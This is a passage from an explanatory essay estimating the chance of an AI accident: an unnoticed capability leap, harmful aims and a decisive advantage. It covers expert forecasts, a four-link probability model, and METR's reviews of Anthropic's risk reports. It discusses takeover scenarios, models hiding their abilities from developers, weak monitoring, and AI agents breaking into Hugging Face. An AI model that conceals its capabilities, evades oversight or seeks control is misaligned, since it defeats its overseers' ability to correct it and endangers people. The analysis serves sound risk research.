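Other forecasts are about speed. Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo discuss the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026). Erdil has criticized Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and Kokotajlo led the *AI 2027* forecast.

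| Who | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | AI takeover | One year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| Christiano, if nobody slows down | Superintelligence | One year | About 33% |
| Erdil | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | About 20% |
| Kokotajlo | Intelligence explosion | Before 2029 | More than 50% |

The figures are hard to compare because they cover different periods. A constant risk of about 1% a year amounts to 10% over ten years, whereas a constant risk of 10% a year amounts to about 65%. Neither Hubinger nor Christiano claims that the risk is constant.

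Surveys of experts have similar limits. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. A 2016 survey came closer to covering sudden progress. Researchers assessed the argument that a feedback loop, with AI doing nearly all research, would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. About 29% thought this argument was likely to be right, 21% thought the chances were about even, and 50% thought it unlikely. But the question was written long before current models, and it covered the rapid progress that might follow once AI did most research, not whether a developer would notice that its AI was more powerful than intended.

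### Multiplying the four links

The probability of the accident itself is the product of the probabilities of its four links, each conditional on the ones before. The following table uses invented inputs for a ten-year period, and its last column gives the worried person's input divided by the sceptic's.

| Link | Sceptic | Worried person | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A leap happens | 0.05 | 0.3 | 6 |
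| The developer fails to notice, given a leap | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| The model has harmful aims, given an unnoticed leap | 0.3 | 0.9 | 3 |
| It gains a decisive advantage, given all of that | 0.3 | 0.8 | 2.7 |
| All four | About 0.2% | About 17% | 77 |

The sceptic's and the worried person's results differ by a factor of 77, although no single input differs by more than a factor of six. They disagree most about whether a leap will happen, less about harmful aims and decisive advantage, and least about whether the leap would be noticed. If the sceptic adopted only the worried person's estimate for a leap, the sceptic's result would rise from 0.2% to 1.35%.

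Even the worried person thinks a leap is unlikely in any particular training run. If companies train fifty frontier models over the ten years, a 30% chance of at least one leap is equivalent to about 0.7% per model, and the sceptic's 5% is equivalent to about 0.1%.

People can go badly wrong by treating the links as independent. Suppose someone can't choose between the two columns and gives each a 50% chance of being right. The correct estimate is the average of the two columns' products, about 8.8%. If they average each row first and then multiply, they get only 3.8%. That is too low because a leap would itself be evidence for the worried column. It would raise the chance that this column is right from 50% to 86%, so the later inputs should go up too.

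Analysts can make a similar mistake about harmful aims. Suppose 30% of the models that make a leap have harmful aims. Developers miss the leap in 60% of these models, because some of the models hide their abilities, but in only 20% of the others. Then 56% of the models whose leaps go unnoticed have harmful aims. An analyst who used 30% instead would get a final estimate about half as large as it should be.

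Estimates can also be too high if they assume a small leap at one link and a large one at another. An enormous leap makes the model more likely to win a conflict with humanity, but it also makes the developer more likely to notice. Someone who imagines a barely visible leap when estimating the second link and an overwhelming one when estimating the fourth is combining probabilities from two different accidents.

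Yudkowsky distrusts this kind of calculation and has called it the "multiple-stage fallacy". He thinks people who divide an event into stages tend to underestimate the probability of each stage and forget other ways the event could happen. The first error compounds, so if each of four inputs is a fifth too low, the product is less than half what it should be. The second error matters less here because the accident is by definition only one route to catastrophe, but the product should not be mistaken for the total risk from AI.

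### Yudkowsky, Soares and Byrnes

Yudkowsky and Soares would put the probability of each of the last two links close to 1 for any superintelligence built with methods like today's. They think training produces aims that nobody chose, and that a superintelligence would find ways to win that people can't foresee. They are much less committed to the first two links, because they expect the same ending if a company builds superintelligence on purpose and knows what it has built.

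Even someone who is very pessimistic about AI might not think the accident very likely. Suppose a pessimist puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 95% but thinks only one in ten such catastrophes would begin with an unnoticed leap in capability. The accident then has a 9.5% chance. A much less pessimistic person, who puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% but thinks two-thirds of such catastrophes would begin that way, would give the accident a 10% chance. These figures are invented, but they show why the accident scenario and general pessimism about AI need separate arguments.

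Byrnes has more reason to worry about this accident in particular. He thinks that if someone discovers the brain-like learning method he expects, the leap could come with hardly any warning, and the resulting AI would be ruthless by default. He sees the steps in the scenario as strongly correlated, since the same invention makes all of them more likely. His estimate depends mostly on whether such a method exists and whether anyone finds it before language models have changed the world. Findings in neuroscience and new learning algorithms would be better evidence about this than the next language model's test scores.

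### AI Impacts and the low rate of leaps

AI Impacts has seen no argument it finds convincing that AI is more likely than other technologies to make a large jump. It considers such jumps extremely rare in technology generally, though it calls the question open. It reached this view before finishing its historical study of technological jumps.

It also answers several arguments that AI is special. One is that a company can copy software almost for free, so the first general AI could quickly become a huge number of them. AI Impacts replies that the same is true of an audio player. New software usually replaces something slightly worse that also had many copies, so copying can magnify a leap but can't easily cause one. This is a good reply to the idea that copying alone would produce something like Sable, but it doesn't apply to Sable's shared mind, which makes the copies more capable together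 than the same number of separate ones.

Another argument is that a general AI's skills might be uneven, so that by the time it reached human level in its weakest field, it would be far beyond people in many others. A self-driving car, for example, has to be safe in every situation before it can replace a driver, and by then it might be far better than people at noticing bicycles. AI Impacts answers that new technology seldom has to replace people all at once, because people can use it alongside their own work first. This has happened in coding, where programmers used AI assistants for years before they could leave whole tasks to them.

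AI Impacts says it would expect more leaps if recent AI progress turned out to include a substantial one on a measure people had already been trying to improve. Claude Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than earlier models, but Anthropic had not trained it to do this. Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, far ahead of forecasts. People had put enormous effort into the problem, but the proof was a single event with no earlier rate of progress to compare it with. Neither case clearly meets AI Impacts' condition, but together they are a reason to raise the estimate for the first link somewhat.

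Someone who agrees with AI Impacts about leaps can still be very worried about what would follow one. Combining the sceptic's 0.05 for the first link with the worried person's other inputs gives 2.9%, which is thirteen times the sceptic's estimate and a sixth of the worried person's.

### Christiano and MacAskill's fast, continuous path

Christiano and MacAskill also think a single giant step is unlikely, but they don't expect AI progress to be slow. MacAskill expects intermediate models that could help make their successors safe, so he has less reason to fear an accident like Galvanic's. Whether companies use those models well becomes a greater concern.

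Christiano thinks a continuous path can be dangerous. In his November interview, he said that if an intelligence explosion happens quickly, people will quite likely lose the ability to control the systems at some point along the way. He also doubts that companies' risk assessment methods are mature enough for them to detect when things start to go wrong. The developers would know they were building something extremely powerful, but they might not recognise when they could no longer control it.

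This is close to the second link without the first. He thinks a system trained entirely inside a data centre could still be too capable for people to compete with, so isolating it during training would not be enough. According to Patel, he doesn't think any single current approach to alignment has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. He hopes that AI systems will work out a solution during the explosion. MacAskill hopes the intermediate models can do the same, but Christiano seems much less confident that there will be time.

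### Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan on institutions

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compared AI to electricity and the internet. They rejected the view of AI as something like a separate species, but did not claim its effects would be small. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan develop this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), which also announces STABL, a nonprofit to study it. They consider advanced AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think it will transform society only as fast as people and organisations can change.

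They criticise what they call technological determinism, the belief that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle. They find this belief among the heads of AI companies and, to their surprise, among some of the industry's strongest critics. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. They want to find out how to make trials faster, rather than assume that superintelligence will remove the delay or that the present rules can't change.

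Kapoor and colleagues don't give a probability for the accident, but their reasons bear on two of the steps that would lead to it. They see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks with easily checked answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers about AI, expert reviewers firmly rejected the results. If AI can't choose and carry out its own research, an intelligence explosion is less likely to produce the accidental leap in power. These tests are a useful correction to research benchmarks where software checks every answer, but models have mastered other tests within months, so the group plans to repeat its own regularly.

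Kapoor and colleagues also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. A hostile model would then face defenders with models of their own and be less likely to gain a decisive advantage. They therefore want society to become more resilient, so that everyone's safety doesn't depend on each company aligning its models correctly. Resilience would help whether or not the developer noticed a leap in capability.

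The weakness of this argument is that institutions mostly slow down uses of AI that need somebody's permission. A hospital has to approve a new diagnostic system before doctors can use it, but nobody at Hugging Face had to approve the agents that broke in. Slow institutions may even make things worse if they take years to fix their software. The argument is stronger about lasting control. A hostile model would have to deal with armies, factories, power companies and governments, and it couldn't take over all of them as quickly as it could steal a password.

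### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers the company's models up to mid-July. It sets out a detailed argument about misalignment risk in eight claims, several of which correspond to links in the accident scenario. Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about. If such misalignment did exist, though, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that the company would prevent a catastrophe. It is more confident about misalignment that it knows about or that appears only in certain situations. The report lists as a limitation that abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grow, which is almost exactly the first link in the scenario.

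In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave as their best guess that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

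This is reassuring about the models of July 2026 but much less so about the accident scenario. A leap in capability would remove the main reason for METR's agreement, and the company might not know the leap had happened. METR's review was also fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but asked for no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions while the company was checking it.

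In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had tested before could solve. The results were consistent with roughly normal progress, which was METR's best estimate, and some further evidence from Anthropic supported this. But METR couldn't put an upper limit on the model's abilities with those tasks, so the tests alone could not have ruled out a much larger gain.

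Anthropic's February report argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research. In May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR was less critical in November, when its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. The review still found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which suggests that experts can disagree about whether a model has passed a threshold even when it was written down in advance.

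Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, criticises such assessments more broadly in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She calls the science of loss-of-control risk "nascent" and says it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months. Companies report results on alignment tests, but outsiders often can't tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on them. If she is right, anyone who gives a precise figure for the third link is relying heavily on judgement.

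### Who changed their minds in 2026

Christiano had been known for expecting smoother progress than Yudkowsky did, but by November he was warning of takeover within a year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that he cited as evidence a METR finding about Anthropic and hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI and Anthropic systems had produced in about a month. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect those algorithms from theft, which he thinks would take at least months. He worries that a company that slowed down for safety after an intelligence explosion had begun might lose its models to a rival that didn't.

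The METR report also affected other forecasts. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its timelines and that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Mowshowitz thinks these changes are in the right direction but came late, since AI companies had been describing their faster progress for months. He puts the chance of AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at somewhat less than 50%, and warns against treating superintelligence that year as the expected outcome.

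Outsiders can't easily judge how much the METR evidence should change anyone's forecast. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it. People who changed their forecasts were therefore trusting METR's judgement as well as the published data.

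The summer's break-ins also changed people's views, including those of some AI company leaders. In August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The next month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down. According to ABC News, he warned that within six months to a year a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards.

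Others changed their views less. Yudkowsky and Soares thought the year confirmed what they already believed. Byrnes no longer predicts that language models will plateau, but still expects a different kind of AI to cause the leap. Kapoor and colleagues take the idea of AI automating AI research seriously, but still expect institutions to determine how quickly it has effects.

Most of the people who changed their forecasts now expect faster progress. Larger steps between models and less time to prepare make several links in the accident scenario more likely. But a company that expects superintelligence next year is harder to surprise than one that expects it in 2040. Someone who now expects faster progress could therefore consider an AI takeover more likely while attributing a smaller share of that risk to an accident.
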